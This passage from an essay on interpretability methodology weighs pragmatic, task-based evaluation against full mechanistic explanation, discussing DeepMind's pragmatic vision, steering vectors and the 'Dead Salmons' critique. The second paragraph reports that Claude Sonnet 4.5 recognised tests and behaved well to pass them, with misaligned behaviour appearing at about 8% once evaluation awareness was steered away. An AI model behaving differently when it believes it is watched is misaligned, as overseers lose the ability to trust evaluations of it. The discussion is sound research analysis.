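Some researchers question whether they need to identify a mechanism at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now judges methods by whether they help with a measurable task that stands in for a practical goal. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as how accurately they reconstruct activations, but says it learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

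Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. They learned something important about the model without fully explaining how it recognises tests.

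A researcher who only wants to control a behaviour may not need a unique mechanism. Liu and Chen accept that an unnatural pathway may not matter if the claim is only that a direction can control the output. The researcher still has to show that the control works on held-out prompts like those in actual use, but does not need a theory of what the direction represents.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, which depends on why the method worked. The Sonnet example illustrates their point better than it does the pragmatic one. The 8% rate is evidence of what the model would do outside tests only if the vector worked by reducing the model's awareness of being tested. If unrelated vectors, like the one about a book on a shelf in the GLM-5 experiment, had also produced a rate of about 8% in Sonnet 4.5, it would be weak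 evidence of how the model behaves in real use. The practical conclusion therefore depends on a claim about specificity, but not on a complete account of the mechanism.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely sides with the pragmatists. It treats explanations as simplified models that are useful for particular questions, but warns that an explanation of a random network can still score well on a test of usefulness that lacks a suitable null hypothesis. The paper says researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm can keep that belief, but identifiability matters even more to them because their evidence has to single out that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations can narrow the choice, but it doesn't always leave just one, as the network with two identical pathways shows.

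Its reply to researchers who expect better methods to solve these problems is less convincing. It points out that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are really statistical remedies. But a better intervention settled the question in the two-pathway network, and that is the kind of progress those researchers expect. Interpretability researchers are also unusually well placed to make such progress, because they can record every activation in a network and repeat any intervention on an exact copy.
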